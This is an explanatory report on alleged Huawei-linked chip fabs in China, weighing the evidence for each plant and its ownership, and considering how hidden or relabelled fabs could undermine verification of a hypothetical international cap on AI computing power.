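# Huawei-linked chip plants in China and the risk of hidden AI chip production

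## What are the Huawei-linked plants, and why would hidden ones matter under a compute cap?

Huawei is a Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and computer chips, and since 2019 the United States has restricted what other firms may sell to it. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, said that Huawei was building and buying chip plants in China under other companies' names. *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, a Tom's Hardware summary of Bloomberg's account of the claim, listed five plants, all for ordinary products such as memory, microcontrollers and image sensors. By July 2026, trade-press reports repeated in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), a TechRadar article by Rahim Amir, put the alleged network at eleven plants or more. Huawei denies that the network exists.

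So far the argument over these plants has been about export controls, but the plants would also matter if governments ever agreed to limit the computing power available for AI. Governments would then need to know how many AI chips each country makes, and the count would be incomplete if outsiders could not establish a plant's real customer or product.

### Fabs, nodes and the parts of an AI accelerator

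A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Its machines build up the circuits layer by layer, and each finished wafer holds many chips, called dies.

Every fab works at one or more process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. A lower number means smaller, more densely packed transistors, which make a chip more powerful and energy-efficient, although the number does not measure any part of the chip. Fabs working at 28 nm make mature chips, which are good enough for cars and household appliances. In May 2026, *China anunță o descoperire revoluționară în dezvoltarea cipurilor*, a report by the Romanian outlet Antena 3 that relayed Reuters, put China's best proven production at about 7 nm. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in advanced chips, was by then at 2 nm.

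The node label may soon be a poorer guide to a plant's capability. In the same announcement that Antena 3 covered, Huawei said that by 2031 its chips would match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process, using a new circuit layout that shortens the wiring inside the chip. It plans to use the layout in its AI chips by 2030. Huawei gave no independent performance data, so the claim is only a target. But if Huawei even partly meets it, a treaty that asked states to report only the node of each plant would miss some of what those plants could do.

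An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. A good one needs an advanced logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of ordinary working memory (DRAM). The HBM sits right beside the logic die so that data arrive fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins the two into one device. Logic dies, HBM and packaging usually come from different factories, so a plant that makes only logic dies cannot produce accelerators on its own. A state that wanted to produce accelerators in secret would have to hide or explain away its supply of all three.

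The newer claims about memory therefore deserve some attention. One of the five plants in the 2023 list belongs to SwaySure, a Shenzhen memory maker that Tom's Hardware said would make memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearables. Three years later, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* reported a claim that Huawei builds and runs DRAM plants jointly with SwaySure, apparently to secure its own HBM for the Ascend line. The evidence is thin, because the claim rests on press reports and analysts' online posts that another trade site had gathered, and Huawei denies it.

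### How Huawei lost its foreign chipmakers

Huawei designs processors through its subsidiary HiSilicon, but it long relied on foundries, companies that manufacture other firms' designs, to make them. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. It added 46 more affiliates in August. The listing cut Huawei off from American suppliers, but chips that a Taiwanese foundry made to Huawei's designs were generally outside US control because they were not American products.

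The department closed that gap a year later with a rule that took effect on 15 May 2020 (Bureau of Industry and Security 2020, *Export Administration Regulations*). A chip made abroad falls under US control if Huawei or a listed affiliate produced the design, or the technology or software behind it, and the plant relies on essential equipment that itself derives from specified US technology or software. Anyone who knows that such a chip is on its way to Huawei needs a US licence to deliver it. Foundries could still ship chips they had begun to make before 15 May if the chips left by 14 September 2020.

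The two leading foundries, TSMC and Samsung, used American equipment and software, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei says it has unconventional way to produce advanced 1.4 nm chips*, so Huawei could no longer get its designs made on their best processes. For a while it was allowed to buy Qualcomm processors modified to work without 5G, and it sold flagship phones with them from 2021 to 2023. Then it turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which built a 7 nm processor for the Mate 60 Pro in 2023, the year Apple moved to 3 nm.

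SMIC got that far with older tools. US sanctions keep it from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest lines, so it uses deep-ultraviolet light, which has a much longer wavelength, and compensates by printing parts of a pattern two or more times. Immersion lithography is the version of deep-ultraviolet printing that shines the light through water.

The American controls apply when an exporter's customer is on the list, or when the exporter knows that the goods will end up with someone who is. A new company with no visible tie to Huawei is not on the list until officials in Washington add it, so Huawei had an obvious reason to want suppliers with other names. The trade group suggested that Huawei might be escaping scrutiny by creating and buying plants under other firms' names without disclosing its own part. The motive is plausible but proves little by itself, since any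 company in Huawei's position would also have looked for ordinary domestic suppliers, and a plant that sells to Huawei is not necessarily one that Huawei secretly runs.

### What a compute cap would ask of states

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that states or firms may build or use for AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines how one state could check another's compliance with such rules. It considers limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and limits on the size of data centres.

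Either limit is in effect a limit on the number of chips. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. Suppose, for round numbers, that one accelerator sustains 10^15 operations per second. The run then takes 10^10 chip-seconds, so 10,000 chips would finish it in a million seconds, or about twelve days, and 5,000 chips would take twice as long. A state with few chips cannot do a very large run in a useful amount of time.

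The parties could try to count chips in the data centres that use them. Wasil and colleagues think that infrared satellite images and electricity data could expose big data centres, because they give off heat and use a lot of power. They also list ways to avoid detection, such as building underground or disguising a data centre as another energy-hungry facility. Customs records could show imported chips, but not chips made in China, which is trying to produce its own. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, while China works on its own chips. He also guessed that China was "probably many years behind". Both remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

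That leaves counting at the source. There are far fewer advanced fabs than places to put a rack of servers, and every accelerator has to come out of one. Under a cap each state would make a declaration, a formal report of its relevant plants, equipment or chips to the other parties or to an inspectorate. Inspectors would then visit the declared plants, in the scheme that Wasil and colleagues describe, to establish how many chips each one makes and whether those chips conform to any agreed rules about hardware. With those figures an inspectorate could keep a ledger for each country:

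chips now = chips at the start + chips made + chips imported − chips exported or scrapped

The ledger is accurate only if the list of plants behind the second term is complete. In an invented example, a state starts with 1,000,000 accelerators and declares a plant that makes 200,000 a year, but not a second plant that makes 50,000 a year. After two years the ledger shows 1.4 million accelerators, but the state has 1.5 million. Every declared data centre could be in order while the other 100,000 chips are somewhere else. At the speed assumed above, those chips could in principle complete the 10^25 run in a little over a day.

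Monitoring features built into the chips may not make up for an incomplete chip count. Wasil and colleagues discuss chips that report their own location or send an alert if someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. These features require the manufacturer's cooperation, and a plant outside the agreement could leave them out.

### Undeclared and relabelled plants

A state could falsify the ledger in two ways. It could run an undeclared plant, which is a fab that it leaves out of its declaration. Someone would then have to find the building before inspectors could ask to enter it. Or it could run a relabelled plant, which it declares with a false description of the owner, products or output. Inspectors would know where to go and may have a right to enter, but they would have to notice that a plant declared as a maker of car chips, for example, was making something else.

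The trade group's 2023 allegations look much more like relabelling. The plants on its list have company names and known product lines, and the alleged secret is Huawei's role in them. Hiding that role would help less under a compute cap than it does under export controls. Export controls depend on who the customer is, so a false owner is enough to evade them. A national chip count depends on what leaves the factory, so an accelerator counts toward China's total whether it belongs to Huawei or to the city of Shenzhen. To cheat a national cap, the plant would also have to misstate its output.

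Listing a false owner could still help a plant avoid scrutiny, because inspectors have limited time and would probably spend more of it at a plant listed as Huawei's than at one listed as a small municipal supplier of power electronics. If the cap also set limits for individual firms, ownership would matter directly.

The main fear is breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement and builds up banned capacity before others can respond. For example, a state could announce that it is quitting the cap when it already has 100,000 unreported accelerators installed and a plant running that can make more. Wasil and colleagues say verification should give early warning, meaning detection before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. A hidden plant shortens that warning time, because part of the build-up happens before the other parties know there is anything to respond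 to.

All of this is hypothetical for the Huawei-linked plants, since there was no compute cap to evade. The people who reported them described a way around American export controls, and according to the 2023 account the plants made commodity chips. One can argue that running plants under other names for years has given China useful practice, and that inspectors would have the same trouble outsiders have had in establishing who controls them. But a rival imposed the export controls, whereas China would have signed a treaty, presumably for something in return and with inspectors on its soil. It might well declare every one of these plants.

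### Where the talks stand

No agreement of this kind is in force, and neither government's published account of the US–China talks on AI mentions a limit on computing power. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry briefing in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington within days. The visit produced a plan for a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported these terms from a White House fact sheet in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same dialogue and channel for the Chinese side. Berkowitz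 noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, said the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The topics suggested for the November talks were modest. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected work on a common way to grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping control, and bringing more countries into the discussion. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in control.

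Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this. Such a promise would not require counting chips or plants. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's summary included a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip restrictions again.

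Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times. The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was set for 27 November, still under the trade-talks mechanism, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

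## Which plants have been reported, and how good is the evidence?

An inspectorate that received a declaration from China would want its own list of plants to check it against. The closest thing to a public list of Huawei-linked plants began with a presentation by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which Bloomberg reported on 22 August 2023. According to *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), a Reuters summary in Business Recorder, the SIA said that Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more, with an estimated $30 billion in state funding. Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, added that the money came from the governments in Beijing and Shenzhen.

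### A trade group's warning

A briefing like this is weaker evidence than a court filing or a company register. The news summaries give the SIA's conclusions without the documents or witnesses behind them, so readers have to judge the claim largely by who made it. The SIA was well placed to know, because its members include Samsung, TSMC, Intel and the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML, according to Mobile World Live, and companies like these tend to notice who is ordering tools and hiring engineers. Its members also have conflicting financial interests. Chipmakers benefit if Washington holds back a Chinese rival, while toolmakers lose a customer. An invented story would have cost some members sales, which counts slightly in the claim's favour.

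Accounts differ on how the claim became public. According to *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (2023), a Telecoms.com article, the SIA gave the presentation to its members and it then reached Bloomberg. Verdict, a business news site, reported that the SIA warned Bloomberg directly at an in-person presentation. A leaked internal warning would be slightly better evidence than a pitch to a reporter, since the SIA would have had less reason to exaggerate.

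The number of plants also changed as outlets repeated the story. Telecoms.com reported two purchases and one new plant. Reuters reported two purchases and three plants under construction, a total of five. Tom's Hardware named five plants and then wrote that Huawei was helping to build at least three more, a total of at least eight. The most likely total is five. Two of the plants Tom's Hardware named, Fujian Jinhua and Qingdao SiEn, are the ones Huawei reportedly bought, and the article probably counted the other three, Pengxinwei, Pensun and SwaySure, twice.

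The $30 billion estimate is no firmer. eeNews Europe, an electronics trade site, treated it as money Huawei had already received, while Reuters wrote that Huawei was still receiving it. The sum is also hard to reconcile with the accounts of Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (SZMII), the city-owned investor reportedly behind several of the plants. Its annual report, *2022 年度报告* (2023), lists total assets of 38.9 billion yuan (a little under $6 billion) at the end of 2022, so SZMII could have supplied only about a fifth of the money by then. This does not refute the estimate, because Shenzhen may have paid through other bodies and Beijing's share need not have gone through the city.

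In June 2022, Table.Media's *Memory chip champion planned* (2022) repeated a claim from Taiwanese websites that city funds would invest 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) in SwaySure, whose registered capital was then 5 billion yuan. The claimed investment is about 50% more than the SIA's estimate for Huawei's whole chip effort. Both the claim and the SIA's estimate are best read as signs that the state meant to spend heavily.

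### From the briefing to the Entity List

In October 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which deals with competition between the United States and China's Communist Party, raised the claim in a letter to the US Commerce Department. The letter asked for urgent action over three companies, Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, signed it.

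The committee's footnotes cite Bloomberg's August 2023 story for the existence of the network. For the plants' ties to Huawei, the committee cited an October 2023 Bloomberg article about Taiwanese firms that were helping to build them, and it told the department that reporters had visited the sites. It cited two pages from Baidu's user forum and its question-and-answer service for SwaySure's joint research with Huawei. It also credited "PRC media" with the claim that Pengxinwei, Pengxinxu and SwaySure are pillars of Shenzhen's chip plans, but the footnote leads to a post on CSDN, where programmers publish their own articles. Of this evidence, only the site visits clearly added new observations to what the SIA had claimed.

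Forty-seven days after the letter, the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put all three companies on the Entity List in a rule that added 140 names. The rule, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), places them among ten firms that "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to help China make advanced chips at home. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen maker of chipmaking tools, is another of the ten.

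A company can be listed if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activity against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide by majority vote. They can draw on intelligence that reporters never see, so a listing deserves more weight than a news story, but it is still a finding of risk. In its passage on these ten firms, the Commerce Department did not claim that Huawei owns or runs any of them. It also made no such claim in its reason for listing Pengxinwei in December 2022, which was a risk that the company would divert goods to someone already on the list.

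The bureau did not publish the evidence behind its decision. It may have gathered some itself, since it said in August 2023 that it was monitoring the situation, but it may also have relied partly on the same press reports as the committee. Outsiders therefore cannot count the listing as independent confirmation of the SIA's claim.

In May 2025 the Financial Times described a Huawei chip network. Its list of companies drew on information from the bureau, according to *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Five of the six companies on the list, all but Pengjin, had already appeared in Bloomberg's 2023 story, as retold by Tom's Hardware. Someone who read only TrendForce's summary would take the list for official American knowledge.

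### The satellite images of Guanlan

The same Financial Times story contains the best physical evidence. The newspaper reported three large sites in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters. One is Huawei's own plant for 7 nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips, and SiCarrier and SwaySure run the other two. The newspaper compared commercial satellite images from Planet Labs taken in 2022 and April 2025. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper also relied on visits to the area and unnamed people close to the manufacturers.

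The pictures show that the buildings exist and have gone up since 2022, but not who pays the engineers or what the plants produce. The evidence for Huawei's involvement in the SiCarrier and SwaySure sites is what people told the newspaper. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, relayed industry experts' claim that Huawei supports the two firms with investment, staff and technology.

Second-hand accounts of this story differ on whether Huawei's plant was working. According to TrendForce, the building was nearly finished but at least a year from full operation, because Huawei planned to rely on Chinese equipment not yet proven in production. heise online reported that Huawei had already started the plant up. TrendForce's version is more believable because it includes a reason for the delay, and getting a new 7 nm line to work is slow even with proven tools. By 2026 Huawei does seem to have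 had production lines of some kind in use. The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* relays a later report that SMIC and Huawei were both testing a Chinese-made lithography machine, Huawei on its own production lines.

It is also doubtful whether Guanlan has three chip plants. Asia Business Daily's Korean summary of the *FT* report called all three sites advanced semiconductor factories. But SiCarrier's main business is equipment, and a factory that builds etching machines is not a fab, though SiCarrier's site may make both tools and chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that has done its own investigation of the network, believes that money raised by SiCarrier is going into fabs for Huawei where Huawei employees work. If that is right, a site that a state declared as a tool factory could also be processing wafers.

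### The plants by name

Inconsistent and similar names make it hard to count the plants across several articles. Two Shenzhen companies have names that begin with Pengxin. One is Pengxinwei, usually PXW, which DIGITIMES's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) calls Pengxin Micro because *wei* means "micro". The other is Pengxinxu, which uses the English name Pensun, or PST, and could easily be counted as two plants. eeNews Europe shortens Pengxinxu to PXX, and TrendForce has "PSR", presumably a slip. SwaySure's Chinese name is Shengweixu, which Wccftech, a hardware site that publishes many rumours, shortens to SWX.

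Washington listed Pengxinwei eight months before the SIA briefing, and eeNews Europe reported that a former Huawei executive ran it. Its products are less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that it specialises in image sensors and radio chips, while TrendForce reports that it makes older kinds of logic chip. One plant could make all of these, so both reports may be right.

There is less evidence for Pengxinxu. According to Tom's Hardware, the SIA claimed that Huawei was helping to build a plant for 28 and 40 nm logic chips. eeNews Europe reported the same month that the company planned a fab. heise online places Pengxinwei and Pensun in the same area as the Guanlan sites, but the satellite comparison covered only the other three. The December 2024 listing is therefore the best public support for Pengxinxu's tie to Huawei.

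SwaySure has the best-documented history of any company on the list. Deng and Pan's *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article of June 2022, reported that SwaySure was incorporated that March and that SZMII was its sole owner, according to the company-register service Qichacha. SwaySure was openly hiring foreign talent at the time. Its new chief strategy officer, Yukio Sakamoto, had run the Japanese memory maker Elpida, and its chief executive, Liu Xiaoqiang, had managed plants for TSMC. The article does not mention Huawei. The Huawei connection circulated widely a year later through the SIA, when the company was already publicly known.

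Huawei is supposed to have bought two plants, Qingdao SiEn and Fujian Jinhua. Neither Tom's Hardware nor the Telecoms.com article gives a date, price or seller, although the purchase of a whole fab should leave some record. Jinhua was already under US restrictions before the briefing, for reasons that may not involve Huawei. According to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Receiving 40 Trillion KRW in Chinese Government Support*, the Commerce Department responded to the SIA's claim by mentioning Huawei, Jinhua and Pengxinwei together as companies under strict controls. That does not confirm a sale. The evidence for SiEn is slightly better because the bureau's 2024 rule connects it to Huawei by name.

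Pengjin was not among the five plants reported in 2023. TrendForce's 2025 list includes it, alongside SiEn, as a maker of power chips, which switch and regulate electric current. The Shenzhen plant that Wccftech calls "PJHT" probably belongs to the same firm. A site in Dongguan, the city next to Shenzhen, is sometimes mentioned with these plants, but neither Tom's Hardware nor TrendForce lists it, and there is too little evidence to grade the claim.

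Of these firms, the accounts above report a founding date only for SwaySure and a construction start date only for the Guanlan sites. The table therefore gives the earliest date on which each plant appears in those accounts.

| Plant and other names | Place | Reported products and node | Dates | Evidence of a tie to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei (PXW, Pengxin Micro) | Shenzhen | Image sensors and radio chips (Tom's Hardware); older logic chips (TrendForce) | On the Entity List since December 2022 | Official record of a diversion risk; SIA briefing |
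| Pengxinxu (Pensun, PST, PXX) | Shenzhen | Logic chips, 28 and 40 nm (Tom's Hardware) | Named August 2023; listed December 2024 | Official record of a risk; SIA briefing |
| SwaySure (Shengweixu, SWX) | Guanlan, Shenzhen | Memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearables (Tom's Hardware) | Founded March 2022; building since 2022; named June 2022, with Huawei August 2023 | Official record of a risk; several unnamed sources. Satellite images show the building |
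| SiEn (Si'En) | Qingdao | Microcontrollers, 28 to 180 nm, and power chips (Tom's Hardware) | Named August 2023; listed December 2024 | Official record of a risk; purchase rests on the SIA alone |
| Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) | Fujian province | Ordinary DRAM (Tom's Hardware) | Under US restrictions before August 2023 | Purchase rests on the SIA alone |
| Pengjin (probably PJHT) | Probably Shenzhen | Power chips (TrendForce) | Named by May 2025 | Press lists, one of them citing US officials |
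| Huawei's own plant | Guanlan, Shenzhen | 7 nm phone and AI processors (TrendForce) | Building since 2022; named May 2025 | Several unnamed sources and site visits. Satellite images show the building |
| SiCarrier site | Guanlan, Shenzhen | Chipmaking tools (heise online) | Building since 2022; finished 2024 (TecnoAndroid) | Official record of a risk; several unnamed sources. Satellite images show the building |

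### The count of eleven

The figure of eleven plants comes from two Korean outlets, The Elec and Quasarzone, according to Tsai and Li's article *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. Citing several industry sources, the outlets reported that Huawei directly or indirectly controls seven chip firms that together operate eleven fabs.

Other accounts roughly support the count of seven firms. TrendForce names six besides Huawei, and SiCarrier would make a seventh, though the Korean outlets may have had a different seventh in mind. The count of eleven fabs is harder to support. The table has eight sites, one of which may only make tools, so the remaining three would have to be second buildings, later phases of existing plants or places that nobody has named. Companies do count fabs this way, and one with two production halls on the same campus may report one fab or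 two.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" is also vague, and could cover a plant that Huawei staffs and finances or one that simply sells it chips. SemiAnalysis is more definite about at least some of the plants, which it "believes" Huawei owns and operates. That wording suggests its analysts have a strong case but no document that proves it.

Wccftech also claimed that at least five of the eleven plants can make 7 nm chips. That would be a big change from 2023, when Tom's Hardware thought none of the plants could make advanced processors. Nothing in the satellite images or official listings supports that figure. The only plant with a reported 7 nm line is Huawei's own at Guanlan. According to TrendForce, it was still at least a year from full operation in May 2025.

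The count that TechRadar repeated in July 2026 came from the storage news site Block & Files, which drew on earlier reports. The figure probably comes from one or two sources in the Korean press, though it now appears in articles from several countries. It deserves less confidence than any single row for Guanlan in the table.

### The memory plant reported in 2026

In July 2026, the trade press carried reports that Huawei, SwaySure and Chinese government bodies were planning a DRAM plant in Shenzhen with a capacity of 140,000 wafers a month. It would process 300 mm (12-inch) wafers, the largest in common use. DIGITIMES's *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* presented the plant as a response to memory shortages.

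tbreak, a technology site, followed the story back to a single account on X called @SemiconductorsX. Wccftech had picked it up from there and rated it merely "plausible", with 55% confidence, and the story then spread to other sites. In it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* the same plan and the same capacity appear as the word of "semiconductor industry analysts" and "industry sources", although the article does note that nobody has independently confirmed them. A reader who came across four or five of these articles could easily think that four or five reporters had found the same thing.

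Parts of the story are also old. According to tbreak's account of the leak, the venture has hired a former TSMC director as chief executive and a former Elpida executive as a strategist. Liu and Sakamoto held those posts at SwaySure in June 2022. Sakamoto died in February 2024, as DIGITIMES reported at the time, so he cannot be a new recruit in 2026. SwaySure may since have hired another former Elpida executive for the same job, but it is much more likely that someone mistook old news for new.

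The plant may not be new either. One of the House committee's footnotes cites a Chinese article from June 2022 whose title announces a 12-inch DRAM plant at SwaySure, with trial production to begin in the first quarter of 2024. Table.Media reported a similar date that same month. TecnoAndroid says the building at Guanlan was complete in 2024. The 2026 reports might describe an expansion of that site, a second plant, or the original plan reported again. Nothing published with them shows which is correct.

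SwaySure may still make memory. Satellites have photographed its site, the company register shows its owner, and the US government thinks it risky enough to list. TrendForce describes it as a supplier of memory for Huawei's cars and consumer devices. Only the number of wafers and Huawei's share in a new joint plant rest on one anonymous account. Until a better source turns up, estimates of what China can make should not include the 140,000 wafers a month.

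### Huawei's denials

Reports differ on what Huawei has denied. The August 2023 Reuters summary includes only Huawei's standing denial that it is a security risk, which does not address the plants. According to TecnoAndroid, Huawei denied links with SiCarrier and SwaySure in 2025. it-daily reports that Huawei has also denied operating its own network of state-backed fabs, and TechRadar reports that it denies the 2026 story about joint memory plants.

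These denials are weak evidence either way, because Huawei would be expected to deny the claims whether or not they were true. Admitting to them would make it easier for Washington to cut off the plants that are not yet on the Entity List and to refuse licences for those that are. Huawei could have supported its denials by publishing its contracts with the plants or letting reporters in, but few chipmakers would do either for any reason.

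Huawei could truthfully deny operating a network of fabs if Shenzhen owns the plants and Huawei only buys their chips and lends them engineers. The denial of any link to SwaySure is harder to accept, because it conflicts with the Financial Times's sources, the American listing, and the report that SwaySure sells memory to Huawei.

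## Who owns the plants, and who controls them?

Whether Huawei's denials hold up depends partly on what it means to run a chip plant. Five groups can have power over a plant. Shareholders appoint the board. Funders can stop providing money. Managers make the daily decisions, such as which chips to make next. Partners who provide the technology, meaning the recipes and know-how the plant needs to make chips, can withdraw it. A customer who buys most of the output can in practice decide what the plant makes.

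At an ordinary chipmaker, the owner controls all of these except the purchases. At the Huawei-linked plants, different parties seem to control them. Cities own the shares, while the best evidence for Huawei's role concerns technology. An inspector who asked the registered owner for a plant's order book or process recipes might therefore be asking the wrong party.

### The cities' shares

Chinese cities hold their companies through a State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or SASAC. Shenzhen's SASAC owns all of Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (SZMII), which was founded in May 2019. According to SZMII's 2021 annual report (*2021年度报告*), it owned all of the investment company Shenchao Technology, which in turn owned all of Pengxinwei (PXW), registered in June 2021. SZMII described PXW as a foundry for car, phone and connected-device chips and wanted it to have a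 capacity of more than 20,000 wafers by 2025, presumably per month. The description of PXW as "wholly owned" was therefore correct in its first year, according to its owner.

The best record of SwaySure's ownership is the company register, cited by Deng and Pan in June 2022, which showed SZMII as the sole owner. The ownership evidence for the other plants is weaker. Tsai and Li reported in 2025 that SZMII wholly owned four Shenzhen firms: PXW, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Pengjin. A few months earlier, the House Select Committee on the CCP had written only that Pengxinxu was "believed to be ultimately run by" SZMII.

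| Plant | Reported owner | Basis for the claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | SZMII, 100%, through Shenchao | SZMII's annual report for 2021 | Any mention in the report for 2022 |
| SwaySure | SZMII, 100% | Company register, June 2022 | A later register entry |
| Pengxinxu | SZMII, 100% | Tsai and Li; House committee's belief | A register entry |
| Pengjin | SZMII, 100% | Tsai and Li | A register entry |
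| SiEn | "Overseen" by Qingdao's SASAC | Tsai and Li | The size of the city's stake |
| Dongguan site (DGGMT) | Under Dongguan's SASAC | Tsai and Li | The size of the city's stake |

Tsai and Li also relayed a 2023 Bloomberg report that Huawei and SZMII had both invested in PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure. If Huawei had bought even a few shares, SZMII would not be the sole owner. Both claims can be true only if Huawei invested in another form, such as loans or equipment, or if the shareholders changed between 2023 and 2025. The exact percentage also matters under American law, because the suspended Affiliates Rule depends on who owns at least half of a company.

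Tsai and Li interpret the name changes as a way to hide the connection to Huawei, citing Pengxinxu, which they say became Pensun. But the House committee was still using the Chinese name in October 2024, so perhaps only the English name changed. Many Chinese firms choose a new English name for ordinary reasons.

### What is missing from SZMII's accounts

In its annual report for 2022, Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (SZMII) said that its total assets had grown fourfold that year, from 9.7 billion yuan, and that several major production lines were under construction. Puzzlingly, it did not name PXW, SwaySure, Pengxinxu or the toolmaker SiCarrier, which a year earlier it had listed among the companies it had created. The report does not mention Huawei the company either. The two characters of its name appear in the Chinese text only as the given name of a deputy general manager, Lu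 Huawei.

The omission could be innocent. Washington put PXW on the Entity List in December 2022, so when SZMII published the report in June 2023, it would have been prudent to leave such names out.

SZMII's accounts suggest that it no longer controlled SwaySure. A parent company has to include the companies it controls in its consolidated accounts, and satellite images show SwaySure's site under construction in 2022. If SZMII still controlled SwaySure, its accounts should show a large sum for construction in progress, but that line is blank. Its fixed assets were 257 million yuan, far less than a fab costs. SZMII did have 23.1 billion yuan in "other equity instruments", up from 6.0 billion a year before. Under Chinese accounting rules, that line is for stakes that give the holder neither control nor significant influence.

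The rest of the report fits this pattern. SZMII's chairman, Dai Jun, and one of his deputies sat on the board of SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary, in which SZMII has a stake. SZMII's investment director chaired a silicon carbide venture. None of the managers' published biographies includes a post at PXW, SwaySure or Pengxinxu. SZMII also wrote that it had reviewed internal controls at every subsidiary with real business. It named three: Shenchao, a fund manager and a biotechnology company. It did not name PXW, which by then had enough business for the US government to blacklist it.

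SZMII may have transferred its shares to another state body during 2022. Or it may have kept the shares but signed away its voting rights, in which case it could be a plant's only registered owner without having to consolidate the plant in its accounts. That year SZMII surveyed its companies for cases of 控股不控权 (holding a controlling stake without having control), but it did not say which companies it had in mind. State investors in China conduct such reviews for many reasons, so the survey is only suggestive evidence of such an arrangement. The notes to the accounts would probably show what happened, but SZMII left them out of the published version.

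SZMII therefore wholly owned PXW in 2021 and SwaySure in mid-2022. In 2025, Tsai and Li repeated the claim that SZMII wholly owns the Shenzhen plants, but it is doubtful that this was still true in any useful sense.

### Money and managers

SZMII did not have enough money of its own to fund the growth shown in its accounts. At the end of 2022 it owed 23.7 billion yuan under "other payables", about 61% of its total assets. The published accounts do not name the creditors. They are most likely other arms of the city government, since SZMII is a city company that carries out city projects, but the accounts do not rule out others.

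The main claim about Huawei's own funding is the trade group's estimate of $30 billion in state money. *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hmaidi, 2024) described it as money for Huawei to build its own plants or to help other companies build theirs. Huawei could cut off funding to a plant that disobeyed it if the money passed through Huawei, but not if the governments paid the plant directly.

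According to Tsai and Li, Bloomberg also reported that the government had set up SZMII to support Huawei. SZMII was founded in the month the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, but a new city investor takes longer than a few weeks to plan. Its holdings are also much broader than Huawei would need. In 2021 it put 1.4 billion yuan into SMIC's plant in Shenzhen, which was to make 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and older nodes. It also bought a maker of power chips and invested in a chip-leasing company and a new line for China Resources Microelectronics. Some of this helps Huawei indirectly, as any new Chinese capacity does. SZMII's investment in a plant is therefore weak evidence that Huawei runs it.

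SZMII had only 62 employees at the end of 2022, too few to run these plants, so someone else must manage them from day to day. Tsai and Li quoted an unnamed insider who told Korean media that "all of these companies are recognized as being under Huawei" and that factory employees also talk of Huawei operating them. This is hearsay, although the employees are fairly well placed to know whose instructions they follow.

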